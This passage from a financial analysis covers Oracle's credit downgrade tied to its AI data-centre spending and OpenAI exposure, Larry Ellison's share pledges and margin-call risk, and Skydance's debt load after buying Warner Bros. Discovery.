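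Amazon, Google and Microsoft could fill empty data centres with their own work, while Oracle has much less of its own to run. The agency conceded that OpenAI's failure would badly hurt those companies too, according to 董, in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*. As signs of doubt about OpenAI's finances, the same article noted that lenders had cut a loan to the Japanese investor SoftBank, secured by OpenAI shares, from $10 billion to $6 billion because they could not agree what the shares were worth, and that OpenAI had reportedly delayed selling shares to the public until 2027. OpenAI needs outside money to meet its commitments to Oracle, though neither sign means it will miss a payment.

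### Whether Ellison's deals played a part

Neither PPC Land's account of the agency's reasoning nor Caixin's shorter one mentions Larry Ellison's personal loans or his son's takeovers. The forecasts alone are enough to explain the cut. Oracle owed none of the money for the takeovers, and its capital expenditure in a single year was more than three times what the Ellisons put into Warner Bros. Discovery.

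Oracle paid dividends of $2.00 a share in fiscal 2026, including about $2.3 billion to the Ellison trust. Cancelling them for all shareholders would have saved $5.8 billion, about a quarter of that year's cash shortfall. But many profitable companies pay dividends, and Oracle was paying them long before the media deals.

Oracle sold new shares, even though doing so reduces Ellison's percentage of the company. If he had opposed the sale, that could also have weakened Oracle's credit. The market value and share price that Ehsan gave for 20 November imply about 3.12 billion shares, 8% more than in June. If the trust still held 1.16 billion of them, its stake had fallen from about 40% to 37%.

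### What one more notch would do

A cut to BB+ would make Oracle a "fallen angel", a company that drops from investment grade to junk. Some funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds and would have to sell Oracle's. *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in the Bloomberg US Corporate Bond Index, more than any other company outside finance except Amazon. The American junk-bond market is worth roughly $1.5 trillion, so its investors would have to absorb bonds equal to about 7% of the enlarged market.

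One agency alone could not cause all of those sales, because Bloomberg's index uses the middle of the three ratings from Standard and Poor's, Moody's and Fitch. In August 2026, Moody's and Fitch both rated Oracle at the equivalent of BBB, two notches above junk. If only Standard and Poor's cut Oracle to BB+, the middle rating would still be BBB and the bonds would stay in the index. They would leave only if Moody's or Fitch also cut its rating by two notches. Funds with stricter rules might sell earlier, and others would sell because they expected the remaining agencies to follow.

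Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, thought in July that Oracle might have two BBB- ratings by the end of the year. She called a fall to junk a medium-term risk rather than an immediate one, Ranganathan reported.

Borrowing would also cost more. The rates on Oracle's existing fixed-rate bonds would not change, so it would pay more only when it took on new debt or replaced old debt. About $7.2 billion of its borrowings fell due in fiscal 2027. An extra percentage point of interest on that sum would cost $72 million a year. If the increase eventually applied to all $129.5 billion of its borrowings, it would cost $1.3 billion a year.

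A lower rating would affect some contracts sooner. The interest on a $10 billion credit line depends directly on Oracle's rating, and so do terms of $14 billion of debt for a data-centre campus in Michigan. A downgrade could also worsen the terms of other leases. Oracle, which must keep building, could then face higher costs when it had less cash.

By August, Oracle's bond prices already reflected much of the damage. Ranganathan put the yields on its bonds at 7% to 8%, which is normal for junk bonds, compared with 2.5% to 3.5% for Alphabet and Amazon. A further downgrade might therefore move prices less than a cut to junk normally would, though forced sales could still push them down temporarily.

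### The dispute over BBB-

Standard and Poor's kept Oracle above junk because it expected the AI contracts to produce cash in their third, fourth and fifth years, after Oracle had paid for the equipment. It forecast that Oracle's cash deficit would peak in fiscal 2027 and disappear by fiscal 2029. It did not claim that Oracle's current finances deserved an investment-grade rating, and on a 13 July call it described Oracle and SpaceX as "both no doubt outliers for investment-grade".

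The agency also believed Oracle would protect its rating. Oracle had agreed to sell shares, though this hurts existing shareholders, and had begun asking customers to pay in advance. The agency expected Oracle to sell more shares after 2026 if its finances weakened. Bondholders care about that willingness because they gain little if the AI plan succeeds. Brad Briner, North Carolina's state treasurer, told Reuters, "We get the downside risks but don't get as much upside."

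Standard and Poor's said it might cut the rating again if leverage stayed above 4.5, if Oracle had no clear path to positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029, or if the agency became more pessimistic about Oracle's AI strategy or the industry. Chang expects leverage to peak at 4.4, just below the threshold. Earnings a little over 2% below forecast would then raise it to 4.5, although leverage would have to stay above that level to meet the agency's condition.

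Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University who also runs a consulting firm, thought S&P had been too generous. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, cited the agency's forecasts that between fiscal 2022 and 2028 Oracle's revenue would rise by 239% and its debt by 412%, while its free cash flow would fall by 32%. S&P had also said the AI business had "no moat", meaning that nothing stops competitors from taking its customers, and had described Oracle as a "show me" story with limited visibility.

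Koharki questioned the forecast because it showed interest costs rising by 271% while debt rose by 412%. For both to happen, Oracle's average interest rate would have to fall by more than a quarter. That seems unlikely, because its recent bonds carry higher rates than its older ones. The explanation may be that the agency's debt figure includes leases, whose cost companies often record as rent instead of interest. Koharki's objection is a good reason to ask for the details, but it does not prove that the forecast is wrong.

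The revenue forecast is more ambitious. Oracle's revenue was $42.4 billion in fiscal 2022, so a 239% rise would bring it to about $144 billion in fiscal 2028. Oracle expects at least $90 billion in fiscal 2027. If it only just meets that target, revenue would have to grow by 60% the following year to reach the forecast, which would require new data centres to open on time and OpenAI to pay for them.

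Koharki also pointed to the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. By early August, five-year swaps on Oracle's debt had reached 215 basis points, the highest price in 18 years. At that price, insuring $10 million of bonds cost $215,000 a year, compared with about $80,000 for similar companies. In mid-September Koharki wrote that the price had recently been above 200 basis points, a level last reached in the 2008 financial crisis.

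If bondholders recover 40% of their money after a default, as is commonly assumed, a swap price of 215 basis points implies about a 3.6% chance of default each year, or one in six over five years. That overstates the real risk, because sellers of the swaps charge extra for taking it on. Some buyers may also use Oracle's swaps to protect themselves against a general slump in AI. Even so, investors clearly thought Oracle was riskier than its rating implied.

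Koharki and the agency largely agree about Oracle's present condition but disagree about how much weight a rating should give to future earnings. Ratings are meant to be forward-looking, and judging Oracle only by its heaviest years of spending would ignore what the spending buys. But the agency had been wrong by a factor of two about capital expenditure the year before, and it said it was still "playing catch up" with Oracle's plans. BBB- is defensible only if the agency's forecasts for fiscal 2028 and 2029 prove much more accurate than its capital expenditure forecast. The stable outlook is harder to defend because it implies more confidence than the agency expressed in its own remarks.

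### The money Oracle raised

Oracle began to reassure lenders five months before the downgrade. On 1 February 2026 it announced plans to raise about $25 billion from shares that year, in addition to borrowing. The next day it received record demand for a $25 billion bond sale, after its debt had traded like junk bonds for weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026). But in June Oracle revived lenders' worries by disclosing the size of its leases and its plans for fiscal 2027.

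Oracle later completed the planned $20 billion sale of ordinary shares, and in November it raised roughly another $20 billion, half from shares and half from debt. Including the preferred stock it sold in February, Oracle's equity sales in 2026 came to about $35 billion. This supports Standard and Poor's view that Oracle would dilute its shareholders to defend its rating.

Moody's responded on 2 November by confirming its rating of Baa2, which corresponds to BBB, and keeping its negative outlook, according to Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). It thought the whole AI project, including chips and leases, might cost more than $500 billion, and still listed uncertain financing and dependence on OpenAI among its concerns. Moody's put free cash flow at -$35 billion for the year to 31 August 2026, much worse than Oracle's own figures. About $6 billion of the difference arises because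 Moody's normally subtracts dividends as well as capital expenditure.

Fitch had rated Oracle BBB since before the summer. In February it said it might lower the rating if Oracle's debt stayed above 3.5 times its earnings, or above 4 times with rent included. Oracle's reported debt was 4.3 times its earnings in May, so keeping Fitch's rating also depends on bringing that ratio down.

In the quarter to August, Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capital projects, about 30% of its full-year plan. Its free cash flow was negative by only $5.4 billion, probably because customers had paid large sums in advance. Ehsan reported that interest expense rose 55% to $1.4 billion and the contract backlog grew to $664 billion.

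Oracle's shares fell more than 8% on 20 November. Minutes after the stock market closed, the company announced that it had "secured all the funding we need" to fulfil its contract with OpenAI. The financing included credit from suppliers. Oracle expected positive free cash flow in the second half of fiscal 2028, more than $30 billion of it in fiscal 2029, and no need for outside money to grow after that. It also said that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong, an unusual denial of stories that had yet to appear (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

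A rough calculation makes the claim plausible for fiscal 2027. Oracle started the year with $31.3 billion of cash and has since raised about $40 billion. If it runs the $42 billion deficit that Standard and Poor's forecast, pays about $6 billion in dividends and repays $7 billion of debt, it would have about $16 billion left in May 2027, before counting suppliers' credit. Oracle expects to keep using up cash for at least six months after that. A three-month delay in OpenAI's payments, at the contract's average rate, would leave Oracle with $15 billion less.

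"Fully funded" therefore means that Oracle has arranged the money to build the data centres, provided costs stay near the plan and customers pay on time. This funding does not improve OpenAI's ability to pay for them.

Oracle has also limited its options if something goes wrong. At its investor day it promised to raise no more than $20 billion from the capital markets through fiscal 2030, and the November sale used up roughly that amount. Yet Standard and Poor's had based its stable outlook partly on Oracle's readiness to sell more shares if its finances weakened. If OpenAI falls behind, Oracle will have to cut its spending, lean on its suppliers or break its promise, and its shares now trade at less than a third of their peak price.

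## What Oracle's falling share price does to Ellison's loans

Standard and Poor's cut Oracle's rating because it had become less confident that Oracle would repay its debts, which do not include Larry Ellison's personal loans. The banks that lend to Ellison rely on his wealth and the shares he has pledged, so the downgrade did not by itself make his loans riskier.

Worry about Oracle's spending on AI data centres led the agency to lower the company's credit rating and investors to pay less for its shares, which are the main security for Ellison's loans. If The Wall Street Journal is right, some of that borrowing helped pay for his son's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery (WBD).

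### Whether the dates fit

| Date | Oracle share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $328.33 | Record close, after Oracle signed large AI contracts |
| 31 December 2025 | $194.91 | Year-end |
| End of May 2026 | About $226 | End of Oracle's fiscal year |
| 16 July 2026 | $124.21 | One week after the downgrade |
| 11 September 2026 | About $150 | One day after quarterly results |
| 20 November 2026 | $101.19 | Lowest close since December 2023 |
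| 2 December 2026 | $107.81 | Early-morning quote |

The record, year-end and November prices come from Ehsan, and the latest comes from EconoTimes' *Oracle’s Quote Sits Below Four Moving Averages After 3.44% Drop* (2026). The May price is an estimate based on the changing value of shares awarded to Oracle's finance chief, as reported in Gerut's *Oracle gave Larry Ellison and his new co-CEOs nearly $1 billion* (2026). The shares briefly reached $345.72 one day in September 2025, and the November close was 71% below that.

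Oracle's shares rose 2.7% on 9 July, when they should have fallen if the downgrade had driven the price. Investors had known about Oracle's leases and spending plans since June, and the shares had lost 19.4% in one week late that month. The downgrade may have contributed to the low price of 16 July, but the shares began falling well before the downgrade. They then recovered to about $150 and lost a third of that by 20 November, while Standard and Poor's kept its rating at BBB-.

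Seven months earlier, on 11 December 2025, Oracle's shares fell 11% after the company reported a surge in capital expenditure, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Drop Pressures Ellison After Warner Bros. Backstop Pledge* (2025). This is the best evidence that the same worry lay behind both the falling shares and the downgrade. Ellison's net worth fell by $24.9 billion on the day of the drop, three days after Paramount launched its hostile bid with his trust's backing.

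A rating can still affect the share price indirectly, because higher borrowing costs and sales of new shares to protect the rating reduce profit per share. But creditors and shareholders can fare very differently. In November Moody's confirmed Oracle's rating and the company raised about $20 billion, yet its shares fell 19.3% in the week to 20 November. Technology shares in general fell that week, but Oracle was down 48% for the year, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies was up about 2%.

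Ellison's fortune has shrunk with the shares. Forbes valued it at more than $400 billion in September 2025, and Bloomberg at $204 billion a year later, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Larry Ellison Cancels Plan To Sell $7.5 Billion In Oracle Stock* (2026). The two publications use different methods, so the difference between their figures only roughly measures his loss. Between 11 September and 2 December, Oracle's shares fell by about another $42 each, cutting the value of his stake by roughly $49 billion. If his other assets and debts had not changed, he would now be worth about $155 billion.

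### How many shares he has pledged

Ellison had pledged 346 million shares, or 30% of his holding, by 19 September 2025, according to Oracle's proxy statement (Oracle, 2025). The figure of about a quarter that circulated during the bidding for WBD matches the previous year's level, when he had pledged about 277 million shares, according to The Information. By 21 September 2026, he had pledged 413 million of his 1.16 billion shares, or 36%.

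Ellison pledged 69 million more shares in the year before the WBD deal and 67 million more in the year of the deal. Because the two increases were so similar, the latest one is weak evidence that he borrowed for WBD. But the September count came two weeks before the deal closed, and Oracle normally publishes these figures only once a year, so any pledges he made in those two weeks would not yet be public.

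The table divides his stake into pledged and free shares.

| Date | Share price | Value of pledged shares | Value of free shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record close, September 2025 | $328.33 | $114 billion | $267 billion |
| 31 December 2025 | $194.91 | $67 billion | $158 billion |
| 25 September 2026 | $137.10 | $57 billion | $102 billion |
| 20 November 2026 | $101.19 | $42 billion | $75 billion |
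| 2 December 2026 | $107.81 | $45 billion | $80 billion |

The two 2025 rows use the 346 million shares he had pledged by that September, and the later rows use 413 million.

Oracle's share price fell 53% in the year to 25 September 2026, so to keep the value of his pledged shares constant, Ellison would have had to more than double their number. He pledged 67 million more, an increase of 19%. His lenders probably had much more security than they needed in 2025, or he repaid part of what he owed.

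Outsiders don't know how much Ellison has borrowed. According to Osipov's *Larry Ellison pledged Oracle stock on loans*, the Wall Street Journal noted that a pledge may reflect how much an executive could borrow rather than how much he owes. An increase in pledged shares could mean either a new loan or extra security for an old one.

The same prices can be used to estimate how safe Ellison's guarantee to WBD was. Suppose he had needed to pay the full $45.72 billion himself and banks would have lent him half the value of his free shares. At the 25 September price, he could have borrowed about $51 billion, about $5 billion more than he needed. At the 20 November price, he could have borrowed only $38 billion and would have needed another $8 billion from elsewhere.

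Ellison also held about $34.8 billion in cash or securities he could easily sell, Bloomberg estimated in December 2025, according to Analytics Insight's *Larry Ellison Loses $25 Billion as Oracle's AI Gamble Scares Markets*. WBD's shareholders were therefore probably never at much risk of not being paid. But the deal closed on 6 October, six weeks before Oracle's shares reached their low. If the states' lawsuit had delayed the closing into 2027, as the court's order allowed, the guarantee would have depended much more on assets other than Oracle shares.

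The Information asked in November 2025 whether Oracle's falling share price might make the Ellisons less willing to overpay for Warner Bros. Discovery. Paramount had by then offered $25.50 a share and eventually paid $31.

### Why his percentage of Oracle fell

Ellison's stake in Oracle fell from 40.6% in September 2025 to 38.2% a year later because Oracle issued new shares. His own holding stayed at about 1.16 billion shares.

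Oracle's *Form 10-Q Quarterly Report* (2025) lists 2.842 billion shares outstanding in early September 2025, and Oracle listed 2.880 billion in June 2026. Gerut reported that the company sold $20 billion of new shares over the summer at $141 each, or about 142 million shares. Adding those to the June total gives 3.022 billion, and Ellison holds 38.3% of them. Shares issued to employees probably account for the remaining tenth of a percentage point.

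This dilution reduces his voting power but does little direct harm to his lenders, because they have claims on a fixed number of shares and Oracle received about the market price in cash for each new share. The lenders would lose more if Oracle spent that cash badly.

### A margin call worked through

If the price of pledged shares falls too far, the lender can make a margin call, a demand that the borrower provide more collateral or repay part of the loan. A borrower who does neither is in default.

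Oracle's board has emphasised that Ellison has no margin accounts. In a margin account, an investor borrows from a broker, who can often sell the investor's shares without warning if their value drops below a set level. Ellison has term loans, which he must repay by an agreed date. But a term loan can also require the borrower to keep the collateral above a minimum value, and Oracle has not published the terms of Ellison's loans.

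The size of Ellison's loans and the banks' requirements are private, so any calculation needs assumptions. If he owes $20 billion against his Oracle shares and his lenders want security worth twice the loan, they would need $40 billion of shares. The 413 million shares he has pledged would be enough at a share price of $96.85 or higher. If he pledged his whole stake of 1.158 billion shares, the minimum price would be $34.53.

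| Assumed loan | Security required | Lowest price at which the pledged shares are enough | Lowest price at which the whole stake is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $20 billion | $48 | $17 |
| $20 billion | $40 billion | $97 | $35 |
| $30 billion | $60 billion | $145 | $52 |
| $40 billion | $80 billion | $194 | $69 |

With a $20 billion loan, Ellison came close to a margin call on 20 November. Oracle's shares touched $100.25 that day, 3.4% above the $96.85 threshold for a call. They closed down 8.5%, and another fall of that size would have triggered one. From their price on 2 December, they would have to fall about 10% to reach the threshold.

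If Ellison had a $30 billion loan on the same terms, he would have needed to pledge more shares months ago. By 2 December he would have needed to pledge about 557 million, 144 million more than he had pledged in September. He could have done this without the public knowing, because Oracle's next regular disclosure is due in September 2027. A sale would become public much sooner because company insiders must generally report trades within two business days.

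Ellison also secures some of his borrowing with shares in Tesla, SpaceX and his son's company, according to the Journal. If those shares secure part of the assumed $20 billion, Oracle's shares could fall further before his lenders asked for more collateral.

### Why he would pledge more shares before selling

If Oracle's shares fell to $80, the 413 million pledged shares would be worth $33 billion, about $7 billion less than the collateral the lenders required for a $20 billion loan.

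| Response | Shares involved | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge more shares | 87 million | No tax, and he normally keeps the votes |
| Repay $3.5 billion in cash | None | Less cash for other needs |
| Sell free shares to repay $3.5 billion | 57 million | About $1.1 billion in federal tax |
| Default, so that the lenders sell pledged shares | 87 million | About $1.7 billion in federal tax, which he would still owe |

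Selling free shares to repay part of the loan would take fewer shares than pledging them, because each $1 repaid reduces the required security by $2. But he would permanently lose the shares he sold, whereas he could get pledged shares back if the price recovered. He had about $80 billion of free shares on 2 December, enough to meet many margin calls.

He also has reason to avoid the publicity of a sale. On 22 June 2026 he adopted a plan to sell up to 50 million Oracle shares by 24 October, according to 24/7 Wall St. Executives use such plans to schedule sales in advance and reduce the risk of being accused of insider trading. A regulatory filing disclosed the plan on 11 September. He cancelled it the next day without selling a share, and Oracle gave no reason. The sale would have raised about $7.5 billion before tax. Analytics Insight, citing Bloomberg, reported that he had not sold more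 than $1 billion of his holdings in any year since 2010.

Oracle's shares fell by almost 6% at one point on the following Monday, even though a cancelled sale should normally help a share price by removing a large seller from the market. Holloway (2026), in *Oracle Stock Fell as Ellison's $7.5bn Share-Sale U-Turn Backfires*, linked the drop to the cancelled sale, at a time when investors also feared a rise in interest rates. Some investors may have worried about why Ellison had wanted so much cash, or assumed that he would now borrow it.

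Pledging more shares works only while Ellison's unpledged shares are valuable enough and lenders will accept them. If a $20 billion loan required security worth twice that amount, Oracle's price would have to fall another 68%, to about $35, before his whole stake was too small. Lenders could also ask for more security per dollar lent because the shares had become riskier. If they wanted three times the loan, his whole stake would be too small below $52, and the 413 million pledged shares would already have fallen short in September.

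Oracle could also stop Ellison from pledging more shares. Its policy requires him to get clearance before each new pledge, and the board could end his permission to pledge at all. If Oracle refused a pledge during a margin call, he would have to find cash or sell shares. A sale would probably hurt Oracle's other shareholders, so the board would have little reason to refuse then. It could more easily set a limit while the share price was stable.

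A general slump in technology shares would be harder to manage. If Oracle, Tesla and SpaceX all fell at once, several banks could ask for more security in the same week, and Ellison's cash and other investments might already be committed. He also cannot hedge against a fall in Oracle's shares by buying contracts that pay out when they lose value, because Oracle bans its employees and directors from doing so.

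If lenders had to sell, their sales could cause further margin calls. In the example at $80 a share, selling 87 million shares would reduce the loan to about $13 billion and leave 326 million pledged shares worth about $26 billion, twice the loan. If the sale pushed the price down another 10%, to $72, the lenders would have $2.6 billion too little collateral and would have to sell about 36 million more shares. An average of about 29.6 million Oracle shares traded each day in late September, according to Walen (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE:ORCL) Stock Price Up 4%*, so the initial sale would equal about three days of normal trading.

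### How far the dividend covers the interest

Ellison's Oracle dividends came to about $2.3 billion in fiscal 2026, or about $1.8 billion after federal tax.

Interest on a $20 billion loan at 6%, again an assumed rate, would be $1.2 billion a year. The dividend would cover that and leave more than $500 million. At the same rate, it could cover the interest on about $29 billion of loans. Ellison therefore probably does not need to sell shares to pay interest, which helps explain how he has lived on borrowed money for so long.

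Oracle's dividend does not automatically fall when its share price does, so the dividend would keep paying the interest on Ellison's loans during a slump unless Oracle reduced it. It would do little to meet a margin call, though. In the example at $80 a share, Ellison would need $3.5 billion in cash, about two years of dividends after tax, and he would have already spent most of that income on interest.

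Oracle might also cut its dividend to reduce its cash deficit. The most likely causes of a cut, such as late payments from OpenAI, would probably also lower Oracle's share price. Ellison could then lose the income that pays his interest just as his lenders asked for more collateral.

### The objection from Oracle's other shareholders

Oracle's other shareholders, who own about 63% of the company, bear some of the risk of Ellison's loans but get no benefit from them. According to Osipov, The Wall Street Journal warned that if Ellison's lenders sold many shares after a fall, they could push the price down further. The 413 million pledged shares are about 13% of Oracle, and selling them all would take 14 days of average trading even if nobody else sold.

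Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 is the closest precedent. He considered borrowing against his Tesla shares but eventually sold nearly $23 billion worth that year, according to a Bloomberg article carried by The Edge Singapore. Speculation about loans and sales weighed on Tesla's share price, and in 2023 its board limited how much he could borrow against his stake. A founder's outside deal can therefore hurt other shareholders even without a margin call. Unlike Musk, Ellison dropped his planned share sale and pledged more shares instead.

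Oracle's share price has shown little sign of a similar reaction. It fell 3.3% on 28 September, the first trading day after Oracle disclosed the larger pledge, but Walen reported that it recovered fully the next day. Oracle had also just declared that events beyond its control were affecting a data centre in New Mexico, and the cost of insuring its debt had risen to a record. On 20 October, when the Journal reported that Ellison had borrowed for the WBD deal, the shares rose 1.2%. Investors either thought forced sales unlikely or had already allowed for them in the price.

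Shareholders could also complain that the media deals divide Ellison's attention. He is in his eighties and still leads product engineering at Oracle during the largest expansion in its history. He also spoke to WBD's chief executive several times during the bidding and had to arrange billions of dollars of financing. This suggests that the deals took some of his time, but not that Oracle suffered. Two co-chief executives run Oracle day to day.

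The possible conflict of interest is more serious. A shareholder with large loans may prefer decisions that support the share price now, even if they weaken the company later. The dividend is the clearest example. Oracle pays out nearly $6 billion a year while borrowing heavily, and Ellison may depend on his part of that money to pay interest on his loans. But the board has not always protected his position. In 2026, Oracle sold tens of billions of dollars of new shares, which reduced his percentage stake.

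His pay does not change these incentives much. According to Gerut, Oracle gave him stock options worth $117.8 million in October 2025, which let him buy shares at $280 each. He would profit from using them only if the share price more than doubled. Even their original value was only about a thousandth of what his shares are worth now.

In 2025, Oracle's board responded to the concern about pledging. Its governance committee, which reviews Ellison's loans and pledged shares every quarter and has taken advice from outside lawyers, concluded that the arrangements posed no material risk to Oracle or its shareholders, partly because he could repay without using the pledged shares. The 2026 proxy statement repeated that assurance, although the value of his unpledged shares had fallen by more than half in a year.

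The assurance is probably true, but it doesn't rule out the large share sale that other shareholders fear. Ellison could repay his lenders without touching the pledged shares by selling unpledged ones. To raise $20 billion after tax at the price of 2 December, he would have to sell about 243 million shares, equal to eight days of normal trading. The board could reassure shareholders more by publishing the total of his loans, the share price at which lenders could ask for more security, and how much he could repay from assets other than Oracle shares.

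Shareholders have little power to demand this. Oracle's policy bans its other directors and executives from pledging shares to secure loans, with a small exception for shares from companies it acquires, but exempts Ellison by name. A director who receives at least as many withheld votes as votes in favour must offer to resign, but Ellison's votes make that unlikely unless he withholds them too. If holders of 85% of the shares voted (an illustrative turnout) and Ellison backed a director with his 38.2%, about 91% of the other votes would have to be withheld.

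## Whether Skydance can carry its debt

Larry Ellison guaranteed the payment to the shareholders of Warner Bros. Discovery (WBD), but Skydance's lenders depend on what the company earns. Skydance probably earns enough to pay its interest, but interest takes at least half of its earnings. Management has also promised to reduce its debt quickly, which will be much harder.

### What Skydance owes

By Fitch's count, Skydance had $87.5 billion of debt after the closing. Net debt, which is debt less cash, was nearly $80 billion, according to Manfredi (2026), in *Can Skydance Escape Its $80 Billion Debt Burden?*

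Banks sold the $52 billion of new debt to investors in one week, just before the closing. *Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger* (Manfredi, 2026), citing Bloomberg, divides the debt into about $30 billion of investment-grade debt, $12.4 billion of junk bonds and $9.46 billion of loans. When trading began, investors had paper losses of more than $100 million on the bonds, only about 0.25% of what they had paid.

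All of the new bonds are secured, according to the pricing announcement from Paramount Skydance (2026). So are the new loans and the exchanged WBD bonds. Together, the three come to about $64 billion, nearly three-quarters of the total. Paramount had $14 billion of older debt at the end of 2025, which Tracy of Reuters described in March as unsecured or ranking lower still.

That leaves about $9 billion, which may include a $5 billion loan. BNN Bloomberg's *Paramount seals debt commitments backing Warner Bros deal* (2026) reports that 18 banks agreed to the loan in April and that it has a first claim on all of Paramount's assets.

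### How a junk-rated company sold investment-grade bonds

Fitch lowered its ratings of Paramount and WBD to BB, two notches below investment grade, as the deal closed. It cited "materially higher leverage", the difficulty of combining the companies and doubt about the planned savings, according to Manfredi's *Fitch Downgrades Paramount, Warner Bros. Discovery Credit Ratings as Merger Closes* (2026). Standard and Poor's rated Paramount BB+ in March and warned that it might cut the rating by at least one notch, according to TheWrap's *Paramount Downgraded to Junk Status by Fitch*.

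These ratings reflect how likely the company is to default. When an agency rates a single bond, it also considers how much the holder would recover after a default. Suppose Skydance defaulted when its businesses were worth $50 billion and it owed $40 billion to lenders with a first claim (both figures are invented). Those lenders would be repaid in full, and the other creditors, who are owed about $47 billion, would share the remaining $10 billion, or about 21 cents on the dollar. An agency can therefore rate the best-protected bonds higher than the company, and two notches are enough to lift BB to BBB-.

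Skydance's new junk bonds are also secured, so they probably rank behind the investment-grade ones. Bloomberg's *Paramount’s $57.5 Billion of Warner Debt to Mix Junk, High Grade* (2026) noted in February that a borrower normally uses only one of these two markets. At that time the banks expected at least two-thirds of the debt to be investment grade, but the share in the October sale was about 58%.

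### The interest bill

Skydance's interest probably comes to about $6 billion a year. The estimate below combines published rates with assumed ones.

| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Yearly interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New investment-grade debt | $30 billion | 7% (assumed) | $2.1 billion |
| New junk bonds | $12.4 billion | 8.75% (assumed) | $1.1 billion |
| New loans | $9.5 billion | 7.5% (assumed) | $0.7 billion |
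| Exchanged WBD bonds | $12.6 billion | 5.05% | $0.6 billion |
| Paramount's older debt | $14 billion | 5.1% | $0.7 billion |
| Other debt | $9 billion | 7% (assumed) | $0.6 billion |
| Total | $87.5 billion | 6.7% | About $5.9 billion |

The rate for the junk bonds is based on Fischer's report that some of the new debt yields nearly 9%. Investment-grade bonds must yield more than ten-year US government bonds, which yielded 5.3% in October. The WBD rate is the rate on its largest series of bonds, $4.1 billion due in 2042, which Pulse 2.0's *Paramount Extends WBD Debt Offers Covering $14.5+ Billion To September 11* lists. The 5.1% rate for Paramount's older debt is the average on about $7 billion of bonds in Paramount Skydance's accounts. If the assumed rates are all a percentage point too high or too low, the total changes by about $600 million.

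Paramount borrowed at a bad time, when the yield on ten-year government bonds was a percentage point higher than in August 2025, when it was about 4.3%. An extra percentage point of interest on $52 billion costs $520 million a year, about 12 times the one-off fee Paramount paid WBD's shareholders for closing late.

Lenders usually compare interest with earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). In March, Standard and Poor's expected debt to be about 8 times EBITDA at closing, while WBD had estimated about 7 times before any savings. With roughly $80 billion of debt, those ratios imply EBITDA of $10 billion to $12 billion a year, and interest would take half to three-fifths of it. Paramount expects its own EBITDA to reach $3.9 billion in 2026, which would not cover the interest without WBD's earnings.

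After interest, Skydance would have about $4 billion to $6 billion for tax, equipment, redundancy payments and any film spending not yet deducted from EBITDA. (Studios pay for a film before it opens but spread the cost over later years in their accounts.) That is enough to avoid an immediate crisis but not to repay much debt. In November, Skydance said it expected to spend more cash than it took in during 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Skydance Reports $87 Billion in Gross Debt After Warner Acquisition* (2026).

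Paramount's older bonds put little pressure on the company soon, since only about $2 billion of them fall due between 2027 and 2029.

### What the 2029 target requires

Skydance plans to reduce its net leverage to 3.0 by the end of 2029, according to its November shareholder letter (Skydance, 2026). The more it earns by then, the less debt it must repay to reach that target. It also expects free cash flow of more than $10 billion by 2030.

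| EBITDA in 2029 | Net debt at leverage of 3.0 | Debt to repay | Average per year, 2027 to 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | $36 billion | $44 billion | $14.7 billion |
| $16 billion | $48 billion | $32 billion | $10.7 billion |
| $20 billion | $60 billion | $20 billion | $6.7 billion |

Skydance would earn about $16 billion to $18 billion if its current earnings held steady and it achieved all $6 billion of its planned savings. At $16 billion, it would need almost $11 billion of free cash flow in each of the next three years, but management expects free cash flow to exceed $10 billion only by 2030. Savings alone are therefore unlikely to be enough. The company would have to increase EBITDA to around $20 billion or raise money in some other way.

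Standard and Poor's expected slower progress. In March it forecast leverage of about 4 times EBITDA three years after the closing, even with the $6 billion of savings. With EBITDA of $16 billion, the difference between 4 times and 3 times is $16 billion of debt. The agencies and the company calculate leverage differently, which may account for some of that gap.

The savings will also take time. Management is aiming for a "run rate" of $6 billion within three years, meaning that costs should by then be $6 billion a year below their old level. If savings build up evenly from zero, they will total about $9 billion over the three years, before subtracting redundancy and other costs. Interest over the same period would be nearly $18 billion.

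The experts Manfredi interviewed doubted that Skydance could meet its targets without deeper cost cuts, new equity or asset sales. But an asset sale reduces leverage, the ratio of net debt to EBITDA, only if the buyer pays a multiple of earnings higher than that ratio. If Skydance had $80 billion of net debt and $11 billion of EBITDA, its leverage would be 7.3. Selling cable channels that earn $1 billion for an assumed $5 billion would cut debt to $75 billion and EBITDA to $10 billion, raising leverage to 7.5. Buyers are more likely to pay a high enough multiple for a studio or streaming service, but Skydance needs those businesses for growth.

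### The case for growth

Management's best argument that Skydance can carry its debt is the growth of its streaming business. Revenue from the two companies' streaming services grew 15% in the third quarter of 2026, and Paramount+ alone grew 21%. Skydance plans to sell HBO Max and Paramount+ as a bundle from early 2027 and later merge them into one service. A single service needs only one set of software and could spend less on advertising. Customers might also cancel less often because they would have more to watch.

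Much of Paramount+'s revenue growth came from higher prices. Revenue per subscriber rose about 14%, while the average number of subscribers grew only about 6%. Raising prices brings in cash quickly at little cost, but the company can't do it every year without losing subscribers.

Skydance's size should also help. Its channels and streaming services account for more American television viewing than those of any other company except YouTube, according to the shareholder letter, and it owns more than 15,000 films. Management expects revenue to grow by around 5% a year and EBITDA to reach about a quarter of revenue by 2030. It wants most revenue and profit to come from streaming and the studios by then.

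The film business offers some support for this plan. Paramount Pictures expects to release 15 films in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. Management expects the 2026 films to earn over $500 million more in lifetime profit than the previous year's, but this is a forecast by the people who chose the films, and it covers many years of sales. Management now wants to use Paramount's methods at Warner Bros., including earlier test screenings and marketing budgets better matched to each film.

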